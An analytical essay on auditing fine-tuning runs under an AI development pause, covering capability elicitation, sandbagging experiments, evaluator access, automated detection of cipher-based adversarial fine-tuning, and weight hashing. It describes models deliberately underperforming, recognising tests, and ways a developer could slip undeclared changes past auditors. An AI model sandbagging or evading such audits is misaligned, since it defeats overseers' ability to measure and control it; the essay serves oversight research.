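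The usual remedy is to test a "helpful-only" version, a copy of the model trained to comply with every request. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should publish results for versions with and without safeguards. They made helpful-only copies of five of Meta's Llama 3 models and compared them with the originals on 39 open-ended and about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions related to weapons. The table shows three of the five models.

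| Model | Refusals, open-ended | Correct, open-ended | Correct, multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84% to 3% | 18% to 8% | 28% to 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% to 8% | 18% to 15% | 54% to 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64% to 21% | 15% to 23% | 66% to 66% |

Multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the extra training removed refusals without changing what the models knew. Accuracy on the open-ended questions should have risen once the models stopped refusing, but it fell in two of the three models. The open-ended results are poor evidence of either a gain or a loss in ability, because the automated grader was inconsistent, as Bowen and colleagues acknowledge, and 39 questions are too few to measure a change of several points.

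Models rarely refuse multiple-choice questions, because the questions look harmless. These questions are a useful check on knowledge but can't show whether a model can carry out a long task. For that, the auditor needs helpful-only copies of both versions. Making the copies should not undo a security repair, because they are used only for the test and the developer still deploys the version that refuses. However, the copies are themselves dangerous, and the extra training could have side effects. Across Bowen and colleagues' five models, it changed scores on multiple-choice chemistry and on a general benchmark by at most 2 points. That is small for a safety report, but it could use up to two-thirds of a 3-point limit on gains. If the effect is similar for both versions, it cancels out.

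### A short training pass on each version

Prompts can fail to bring out an ability even when nothing blocks it. A stronger method is to briefly train a copy of each version of the model on the kind of task in the test, then compare the trained copies. Larsen and colleagues similarly suggest that auditors checking a limit on pretraining loss use a training pass to bring out abilities that a company has deliberately hidden.

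Researchers have tested the method for a fairly long time on models with abilities they hid on purpose. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made models that performed well only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without it. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because each example contains much less information.

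The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a weaker model, the trained model often performed well below its level with the password, no matter how many examples were used. This is a concern for frontier models, since people may not be able to write good enough examples of the tasks on which a hidden ability would matter most. If a grader can recognise good answers, reinforcement learning can replace the examples. In Greenblatt and colleagues' tests, reinforcement learning usually worked when the model already got some answers right, and failed when its visible answers were so poor that there was almost nothing to reward.

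Heavier training does not always raise the score. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss with OpenAI's best reinforcement-learning methods, assuming an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing. In cybersecurity, where the model never refused, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and none of the other methods they tried added more than 4 points. They attribute the remaining failures mostly to general weaknesses, such as managing time poorly and abandoning promising approaches too soon. The elicitation gap in cybersecurity may have been small, because OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on similar work. It may also have been larger than these methods could reveal.

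OpenAI did not give the rival open models in its comparison the same training as its own model, so it underestimated their worst-case ability. An audit should put equal effort into the baseline and the new version, but if that isn't possible, the new version should get more. Any error will then tend to overstate the gain, so the auditor will be more likely to stop a harmless run than to pass one that broke the limit.

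There is no agreement on how much training counts as elicitation. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), which considers how to measure what models can do without visible reasoning, notes that a lot of training on the test's own kind of task may give the model new abilities, while with too little the evaluator may miss abilities that the model is withholding. In an audit, there is also a risk of hiding a real difference between the two versions of the model, because their scores would converge if a long training pass taught both everything they needed for the test.

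A short round of training, with the same examples, number of steps and settings for each version, is therefore the best compromise. The auditor should keep the training examples separate from the scored questions and use practice questions, not the test itself, to decide when to stop training. It should also avoid tasks that a model can pass by memorising one answer. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a UK AI Security Institute study of hidden abilities, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained models on one winning game of noughts and crosses. Most of the models then won nearly every game because the computer opponent always made the same moves.

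### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

To calculate the elicitation gap, an auditor must be able to separate what a model can do from what it usually does. Researchers disagree about where that line falls for reinforcement learning. Some think this training makes a model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve, while others think it can also teach the model to solve problems that were out of reach.

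Researchers usually test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem and counting the problems it solves at least once. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises its success rate from 5% to 50%, the single-attempt score rises tenfold, but the 64-attempt score can rise by only 4 points. If training instead raises the success rate from zero to 5%, the single-attempt score rises by only 5 points, while the 64-attempt score rises from 0% to 96%.

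Much of the evidence from mathematics favours the first view. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues that untrained models catch up with their trained versions when both get enough attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found the same pattern with a larger model, Qwen3-14B. Reinforcement learning raised its single-attempt score by 2.1 points but lowered the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. These percentages would fit a test of 30 problems, in which case the trained model solved just one fewer. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved every one at least once in 64 attempts.

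To study how the improvement comes about, Zhang and colleagues let the original Qwen model write its answers but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. The insertions made up about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the gain. When both got 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. The original model could apparently carry out most of the steps but often chose the wrong direction. But each inserted token also influenced everything that followed, so the trained model may have contributed much more than 4% of the reasoning.

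There is a theoretical reason to expect this result: in ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own successful attempts, so it learns nothing from problems it never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this argument, but also argues that a curriculum, or training in planned stages, can take a model beyond its original limits. Longer training may also help. When *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* continued a run for 2,000 steps after it seemed to have levelled off, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The grading was lenient, so better formatting is unlikely to explain the rise.

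Tasks with tools give more support to the second view. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching a set of documents. On questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the trained model solved 5 problems out of 100 that the original could not solve in 64 attempts, and lost 1 that the original could solve. On mathematics, which the training did not cover, it gained 3 and lost 3.

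These counts are too small to settle whether reinforcement learning adds abilities. If training made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur about 22% of the time. Zhai and colleagues have better evidence that reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies worked examples, have different effects. After training on the same 200 problems, the reinforcement-learning model solved 9 problems that the supervised model could not, and the supervised model solved 1 that the reinforcement-learning model could not. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

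Counting successes over many attempts can also overstate ability, because some successes are guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give the right answer at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Guessing helps explain why weaker models catch up when given many attempts. These studies are also weak evidence about runs like the ones that produced o1 and o3, because the models they tested were much smaller than frontier models and had far less reinforcement learning.

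Some post-training adds ability whichever view is right. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the dispute, describes evidence that training a model on a stronger model's answers increases the number of problems it can solve when given many attempts.

### Which gains a pause should count

If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the model already has, a developer could argue that it does not advance the frontier and should not count towards the gain limit. The argument has some force when a computer can check answers cheaply. A user who wanted working attack code could run the baseline model 64 times and keep the version that worked, so a more reliable model would mainly save them money.

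A model that gets one answer in 64 right is little help when nobody can easily tell which one it is. Someone following a laboratory protocol or a research plan, for example, needs a good answer on the first attempt. Gains in reliability also compound over long tasks. If a task has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes about 61% of the time. The model may have learned nothing new about any single step, but it can now do work that it almost never completed before.

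A pause meant to keep stronger models out of use should therefore count gains in reliability, whichever side of the dispute is right. The auditor can do this by limiting how much the average success rate per attempt may rise. The dispute matters more for how far post-training can go while pretraining is paused. Gains from reinforcement learning should eventually run out if it only brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, but a pause on pretraining doesn't impose that limit if reinforcement learning also adds new abilities.

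The dispute is also a reason to keep the elicitation pass short. A run might make the model much more reliable by bringing out an ability that the baseline already had. A long training pass on the baseline could bring out the same ability, so the two trained copies would score about the same and the run would pass, even though the model had become much stronger in everyday use. To prevent this, the auditor should also compare the two versions without the extra training, each with its best prompt, and fail the run if either comparison shows too large a gain. Some harmless runs would fail as a result, but using each version's best prompt should remove most gains that come only from better formatting.

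### Low scores on purpose

The developer has an incentive to score high before the run and low after it. At first, this helps with elicitation. If the developer shows the auditor how to get the best from the current model, the baseline becomes more accurate, and the auditor can use the same methods on the new version. But the new version may still underperform. Deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging, and either the developer or the model itself may be responsible for it. A failed attempt to remove a dangerous skill can also leave the skill hidden.

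A model that recognises a test can sandbag, but recognition alone does not change its score. Recognition matters in an audit if fine-tuning makes the model better at recognising tests and the model behaves differently when it recognises one. 机器之心 reported that the largest of four recent Claude models showed the most signs of recognising tests, so the problem may grow with ability. The auditor can count how often each version mentions being tested and treat a sharp rise after fine-tuning as a warning. Finding no such remarks is only weak reassurance, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

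A company might make its model underperform on tests of AI research ability, which is known as sandbagging. The AI Futures Project writes that this "seems likely to be detectable". It proposes fine-tuning the model on AI research tasks and having AI auditors review the company's research for signs that it trained the model to sandbag.

Taylor and colleagues' experiment is a demanding test of the first method. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests. It also taught some of the models odd but harmless habits, such as using double negatives, to cause false alarms. One honest model had no such habit and was a small open model padded to look larger. A second team had to identify the sandbaggers.

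| Stage | Methods allowed | Time (person-hours) | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Reading answers, varying prompts, examining the model's internal activity | 160 | 1 of 5 |
| Second | The same methods, plus training the models | 80 | 2 of 5 |

In the first stage, the investigators accused all three honest models and missed one of the sandbaggers. Reading the models' answers was particularly misleading. An automated reviewer took one honest model's score of 49.9% as a sign that the model was aiming for a middling result. Measurements of internal activity pointed to one of the sandbaggers, but some models' odd habits also triggered them, and the investigators did not rely on these measurements.

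Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. Training on a single worked example from the relevant test brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models. The investigators ran out of time to try this on tasks with software tools, and Taylor and colleagues confirmed only afterwards that it worked there. But the same training raised some honest models' scores by about 10 points, so a large rise did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Training on a different kind of task did not work reliably, because a model can sandbag on one test and not on others.

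The results are probably too pessimistic about ordinary audits because of the honest models' confusing habits. In an earlier practice round with simpler models, where the honest ones had no such habits, the investigators caught one of two sandbaggers and accused no honest model. But the results may also be too optimistic, because the researchers trained the underperformance into the models directly. They warn that a model that sandbags for its own reasons might be harder to train out of it. Five models are also too few to give reliable success rates.

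Better methods for revealing hidden abilities may follow. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal organisation changes when it suppresses an ability, and they used these changes to improve existing elicitation methods. This requires access to the model's weights. *What Lies Beyond Perception* predicts that adding random noise to the weights should also disrupt concealment. Taylor and colleagues tried a noise-based method after their experiment but got ambiguous results.

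The experiment did not test the AI Futures Project's second method, reviewing the company's research. An auditor with complete records could use this method to catch a developer that deliberately trained a model to underperform. It would be less useful if the model had begun to sandbag without anyone intending it, since none of the research would have been meant to cause sandbagging. The automated reviewer's mistake is also a reason for a person to check any accusation that an AI auditor makes.

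"Likely to be detectable" is therefore too strong for tests that only observe a model's behaviour. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that an auditor who can train the model on the tested tasks will probably bring out much of a hidden ability. That may be enough for a pause, because the verdict depends only on the size of the gain. Suppose a short training pass raises the baseline model's medical-coding score from 62% to 64% and the new version's from 63.8% to 72.8%. The trained copies differ by 8.8 points, so the run fails a 3-point limit. The auditor doesn't have to establish whether the developer cheated, the model held back or the first set of prompts was poor.

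The audit should also raise fewer false alarms than Taylor and colleagues' experiment did, because if training raises the scores of an honest baseline and an honest new version by 10 points each, the two rises cancel. The rises will not always be equal, though. On one test, training raised a sandbagger's score by about 35 points, while its password raised it by only 13, so the training did more than undo the sandbagging. An auditor could estimate this error by running the same pass on several earlier versions of the model that nobody suspects, and widen the margin for the verdict accordingly.

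## What evaluators need to see

Several steps of the audit depend on access that a developer can refuse. An auditor can't run a training pass without permission to fine-tune, or search for leaked test questions without the training data. The EU's code calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a taxonomy that separates access to the model, information about it and time to test it.

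### What each kind of access shows

At a minimum, an auditor must be able to send questions to both versions of the model and read the answers, which is enough to calculate the capability change. This access poses little risk to the developer, because the weights stay on its own computers and a leak would expose only some of the model's output. The developer also has to keep the baseline running after a newer model replaces it, or nobody can repeat the test. But the auditor can't tell from the answers alone why a score is low.

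The model's raw reasoning, the text it writes before it answers, can help show whether it failed at a problem, declined to try or held back. The probabilities it gives to possible tokens make some tests more precise. Sharing either can expose trade secrets. Researchers have used token probabilities to work out internal dimensions of closed models, and a rival could train its own model on leaked reasoning.

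With a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, an auditor can tell whether fine-tuning changed the model's ability or only its willingness to answer. Charnock and colleagues class this as "black-box" access, the shallowest kind, because the evaluator still only sends prompts. The risk is greater than one would expect from that label, since a malicious evaluator, or a thief with the evaluator's password, could use such a version to plan a cyberattack.

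An auditor with permission to fine-tune the model can look for abilities that prompts don't bring out. The permission has to cover data that the company's safety filters would normally reject, such as attack code. The auditor's training examples, and any method it finds for bypassing safeguards, could help attackers if they leaked. During a pause, fine-tuning may also produce a stronger model than the one under audit. The developer should therefore lock up the fine-tuned copies with the weights awaiting a verdict, and delete the copies afterwards.

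With access to the weights and the model's internal activity, an auditor can check that it is testing the right model and look for signs that the model is suppressing a skill. This access carries the greatest risk of theft, because whoever copies the weights has the whole model. The developer can reduce the risk by keeping the weights on its own computers and letting the auditor run measurements there on a read-only copy, which also prevents tampering. When Charnock and colleagues wrote, no outside evaluator had tried full access on a closed model.

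The training data and code serve a different purpose, which is to help the auditor check whether the developer carried out the run it declared. They also help the auditor choose tests. But they contain much of what a competitor would want to know, and an evaluator who works for several companies could accidentally pass on methods. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that had given evaluators more than an outline of its training data, such as which topics it included or left out.

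Evaluators may need access to staff as much as to documents, though the taxonomy does not list staff as a separate category. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that "these auditors need access to people, primarily". The logs might not make clear why a run used twice its declared compute, but an engineer could explain it in ten minutes.

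Charnock and colleagues suggest that the lowest of their three access levels may be enough when a developer releases a minor update. That is reasonable for a safety review, but it works badly for a pause, because the auditor has to find out whether the update is minor. A fine-tuning audit needs permission to fine-tune, which is part of their middle level, and a detailed view of the training data, which is part of the highest. It usually doesn't need the deepest access to the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues consider the middle level "clearly within reach" for frontier companies.

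### An automated auditor with the training data

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested an AI auditor that has much of this access, but they were studying a different problem. Companies such as OpenAI let customers fine-tune their models, and a customer can use this service to remove a model's safeguards with training data that may look harmless. In one attack, the customer teaches the model a cipher, then uses it to send harmful requests and receive harmful answers.

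The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, with tools for reading the training data, questioning the model before and after fine-tuning, and running 330 harmful requests. It could also adapt those requests to a suspected attack, for example by encoding them in the attack's cipher. It then gave the fine-tuning run a risk score from 0 to 10. The team used eight attacks from earlier research and five harmless runs, all on OpenAI models, and audited each 20 times with each set of tools.

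The share of attacks the auditor detects depends on the score threshold for raising an alarm. The table shows the detection rate at thresholds that produce false alarms in 0%, 1% and 5% of audits of harmless runs.

| Tools | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Reading the training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Both, plus adapted harmful requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
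| All tools, including data summaries and code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The main result, a 56.2% detection rate with all tools at a 1% false-alarm rate, is fragile. There were only 100 audits of harmless runs for each set of tools, so a 1% rate means a single false alarm. With a threshold strict enough to avoid that false alarm, the detection rate falls to 6.2%. The 100 audits also covered only five different models.

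Egler and colleagues report that the auditor caught every attack at least some of the time with at least one set of tools. When it examined only the data, it had the most trouble with ciphers, datasets in which only 1% of the examples were harmful, and lists of numbers written by a misaligned model. Such lists look meaningless but can pass on that model's behaviour. The auditor also struggled to recognise some harmless runs as harmless, partly because ordinary fine-tuning can slightly weaken a model's safeguards by accident.

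The auditor was looking for harmful behaviour, not for gains in capability. A model that has become much better at AI research may still politely refuse every harmful request. A small gain in capability is also harder to detect, because it can't be seen in any single answer, whereas one harmful answer can expose an attack. We can therefore infer little from the detection rates about how well such an auditing agent would do in a pause. In the study, a customer was also trying to deceive the company, and the auditor could rely on having the real training data. In a pause, the company supplies the data and may be the one trying to deceive the auditor.

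Access to the training data would probably help here too. Without it, the auditor caught almost nothing by questioning the two models, because the auditor didn't know what to ask. An auditor with a fixed set of general tests could miss a narrow gain in capability for the same reason. When the developer declares a run, an AI agent could read the data and list the skills that the run might improve. The auditor could then add questions on those skills to the test plan before anyone sees a score.

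### What outside evaluators get today

Most outside testing has been done shortly before a model's release, under time pressure. The EU's code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators with under three weeks can usually run existing tests but not design new ones or repeat ones that went wrong. The short time would matter less in a pause audit, where the auditor repeats tests it has already prepared.

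Government evaluators have had deeper access to safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), several versions of the filters that block dangerous requests, along with details of their design and known weaknesses. This access helps evaluators find ways around the filters, but not measure whether a model has become more capable.

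The terms on which METR reviews Anthropic's reports have changed quickly. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a company report from February 2026, Anthropic shared five passages it had redacted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The later *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review or cut any part of it, but made no redactions.

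In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require redactions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

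The first results under high access came out on 5 November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The terms therefore allow public disagreement, but the evidence was harder to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

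OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms give them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

Evaluators have also complained about when they get to test. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught incidents like the one involving Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. The before-and-after audit has the same weakness unless the auditor also tests checkpoints during the run.

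### Evaluators inside the company

In the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law requiring embedded evaluators. The law's other four principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a limit on the pace of the frontier. Amodei thinks halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, so the evaluators would be checking a slowdown.

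The idea comes from Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), which describes a team of outsiders with continuing access to a company. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei calls this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" and compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

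Embedded evaluators could help audit fine-tuning by watching each run as it happens, comparing the data with the declaration and asking engineers about anything odd. They could also work with sensitive material on the company's premises instead of taking copies away. But current plans give them other work, so checking whether each fine-tuning run raised capability would be an addition. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) recommends continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every quarter, and clear routes for escalating concerns. The assessments would first cover the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, those agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment.

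Much of the criticism dates from September but applies equally to the November version. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, because it has close social ties to Anthropic, too few staff, and no authority that the company couldn't take back. Anthropic's evaluators are there by invitation, unlike a bank's supervisor, whom the bank can't dismiss. A law would fix the problem of authority, which makes the November proposal stronger than the voluntary commitment, but it would not provide the staff or loosen the social ties.

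However, a law is not close. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects more interest once Democrats take control of Congress in January, but says the White House may resist. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow.

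Working inside a company may also make evaluators less willing to criticise it. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators would help, but each newcomer would need time to learn the company's systems. In a fine-tuning audit, people outside the company could choose the tests and decide the verdict, while the embedded team supervised the runs and gathered the evidence.

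Embedding could affect the scores. Krywko describes an experiment by researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, who gave models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but the gains an audit looks for are also small. The auditor should test both versions from the same kind of account, preferably one that looks like an ordinary customer's.

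Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that the science of auditing is less advanced than discussion of it suggests. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control, she argues, and companies rarely make safety claims that an outsider could prove or disprove. This objection has less force against a fine-tuning audit, because the claim that a run raised no tested ability by more than 3 points is specific and auditors know how to test it, though hidden abilities remain a problem. Such a claim also suits the approach in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), under which evaluators try to verify or falsify particular claims by the developer. Apollo Research warns that embedding may achieve little if the findings don't affect a company's decisions. In a pause, a failed audit would therefore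 have to block the model automatically.

### How much work the audits would take

To see how much work a full audit could take, suppose it covers general ability, biology, cybersecurity and AI research. The auditor tests both versions of the model on each subject, once with the best prompt and once after a short training pass, which makes 16 tests. Each test has 500 questions or tasks, and the model attempts each one ten times.

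If each task in the cybersecurity and AI research tests takes the model an hour, the tests need 40,000 hours of running time, or 40 hours with 1,000 copies of the model working at once. Assuming each attempt uses a million tokens at $5 per million, the tests cost $200,000, not counting the auditors' time.

| Step | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Reading the declaration and searching the data | 2 |
| Finding prompts and training copies (4 subjects, 2 versions) | 8 |
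| Running and checking 16 tests, half a day each | 8 |
| Verdict and report | 2 |
| Total | 20 |

A team of four could finish a full audit in a working week. An auditor who works 200 days a year could do the equivalent of ten, so a team the size of METR's at Anthropic could do about 60 a year if it did nothing else.

A large developer probably makes far more runs than that, if the count includes experiments and models fine-tuned for customers. At 1,000 runs a year, full audits would take 20,000 person-days, or 100 full-time auditors for one company. These auditors would be hard to find. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, and people with those skills can usually work for the developers instead.

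Sorting runs into risk tiers would reduce the auditor's work. The auditor could reserve full audits for long reinforcement-learning runs, runs that use a stronger model's answers, and models that the developer's own researchers will use. Ordinary runs would get automated tests and a few days of human checking, and the smallest runs would get only automated tests. The developer writes the declaration that determines a run's tier, so it has a reason to make the run sound harmless. The auditor could discourage this by giving a random sample of the smallest runs a full audit. The table assumes that checking a run takes three days and that 5% of the smallest runs raise a false alarm.

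| Runs | Number per year | Treatment | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 40 | Full audit | 800 |
| Medium risk | 160 | Automated tests and human checks | 480 |
| Low risk | 800 | Automated tests, with human checks of 40 false alarms | 120 |
| Random sample of the low-risk runs | 40 of the 800 | Full audit | 800 |

The total is 2,200 person-days, which would take 11 auditors instead of 100. The 80 full audits would use about $16 million of computing a year, which a frontier developer could easily afford.

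Random selection works better against repeated cheating than against a single breach. If one in 20 low-risk runs is randomly selected for a full audit, a developer that misdescribes one run has a 5% chance of having it audited. If it misdescribes ten, the chance that at least one is audited is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%, and with 45 it is 90%. These figures are upper limits on the chance of detection, because even a full audit can miss a capability gain. The auditor should select the runs only after the developer has handed over the final weights, and by a method that neither side can predict. Otherwise, the developer could behave well on the selected runs alone.

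An automated auditor would need an exemption from safeguards that block work with dangerous material, and someone would have to guard the exempted model. Egler and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 because the safeguards on Opus 4, a stronger model, made it refuse some of that material. The auditor also shouldn't be a model made by the company under audit. Automated tests with standard prompts are poor at bringing out hidden ability, so a developer that wanted to hide a gain would aim for the lowest tier of testing.

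### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

Evaluators have no settled source of funding. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the field, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. There may therefore be enough money for the audits, but an evaluator paid by the company it audits may worry that failing too many runs will lose it the next contract.

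More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling for evaluators who do not belong to a frontier company, do other significant business with it or take payment that depends on their findings, and who have full editorial control. Anthropic's own criteria also rule out evaluators who hold shares in the company or depend on it. Accenture may be a difficult case because it helps businesses deploy AI and could lose work if its verdict kept a popular model off the market.

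The letter also asks companies to use several evaluation organisations and to let them publish their disagreements. But companies still choose their evaluators, so they can meet every condition and still pick the most lenient organisation. A pause agreement could prevent this by charging all developers a fee and having a public body assign the auditors. If the pause covered rival countries, each side would probably also want a say in who audited the other's companies.

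Sharing evidence with more evaluators creates more places where it could leak. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, when they tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but the incidents are a reason to keep weights and training data on the developer's site. Testing there, however, exposes the auditor's private questions to the developer. Protected computing environments could in principle keep each side's secrets from the other, but Charnock and colleagues think they need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale.

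Publication rights are a harder problem in a pause than in ordinary evaluation. A developer has a fair reason to redact the details of a method that raised capability, because publishing them would help others advance the frontier. Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Amodei has ruled out cutting a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but outsiders can't check that promise without seeing the deleted text. The public report could give the verdict, the measured gain, its margin of error and the number of questions, since none of these reveals how the developer trained the model. A second evaluator, chosen by someone other than the developer, could read the full evidence and state publicly whether it supports the verdict.

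## Undeclared runs and substituted models

Even an honest verdict on a fine-tuning run applies only to the run the developer declared and the weights it handed over. The developer may also have carried out undeclared runs, or deployed a different model from the one it gave the auditor. Test scores can't rule out either possibility, because the tested model gives the same answers whether or not the developer did either.

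### A fingerprint of the weights

The usual defence against a substituted model is a cryptographic hash, a short number that a standard formula calculates from a file. One common formula, SHA-256, always produces a 256-bit number, which can be written as 64 characters. The same file always has the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. There are about 10^77 possible hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files that share one. At two bytes per weight, the 200-billion-weight model in the medical-coding example would be a 400-gigabyte file, but its hash would fit on one line of a form. Nobody can work out the weights from the hash, so the developer can file it without revealing the model.

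In an audit, the developer would file the starting checkpoint's hash with its declaration, and the new weights' hash as soon as training ended. Before each test, the auditor would hash the file on the test computers and compare the result with the filed hash. If the model passed, the auditor would repeat the check on the computers that serve customers, at times the developer couldn't predict. A match shows that the two files are identical and that the weights existed by the filing date.

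A proposal from November 2026 adds a waiting period to the same step. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) favours a rule that would bar a company from using a checkpoint internally, except for safety testing, until X days after filing its hash with an auditor. X would start at 10 and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to find, such as those that appear when many copies of a model work together. The company could keep training the checkpoint in the meantime, since annawang argues that blocking training as well would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints. The auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific emergency.

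Amodei has proposed a similar wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a new frontier model in AI research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put these figures into the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers kept using the previous AI model, which was only slightly weaker. The wait therefore does little to slow progress. It would be more useful in an audit, where it would let the auditor finish testing before the developer's own staff can benefit from the new weights. Ten days would be enough for the week-long full audit described earlier and perhaps one retest.

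The proposal would need one large change for a pause audit, which requires a hash for every version of a model, whatever the developer thinks of its ability. The proposal covers a family of models only once a checkpoint in that family is substantially more capable than the last model to complete the wait. The developer makes that judgement first and faces a penalty if it is wrong. Most fine-tuning runs would therefore be exempt, including any whose gains the developer had underestimated.

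### What a matching hash leaves open

A hash identifies a file, but it does not show what the model can do, how the developer trained it or what other models the developer has. A matching file on a disk also does not prove that the same file answers customers' requests. Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that when a company publishes safety results today, no outsider can confirm that the tested system is the one they are using. Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, contrasts this with operating systems, where each component normally has a hash.

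A developer could also load the approved weights and then add a small set of LoRA weights from an undeclared run. The approved file would still have the right hash, but the model would behave differently. The auditor therefore needs hashes of any added weights and of the software that combines them.

Developers often round a model's weights to fewer bits so that it costs less to run. This gives the file a new hash but may barely change the model, so a mismatched hash is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove cheating. The developer should file a hash for each rounded version, and the auditor should briefly test each version.

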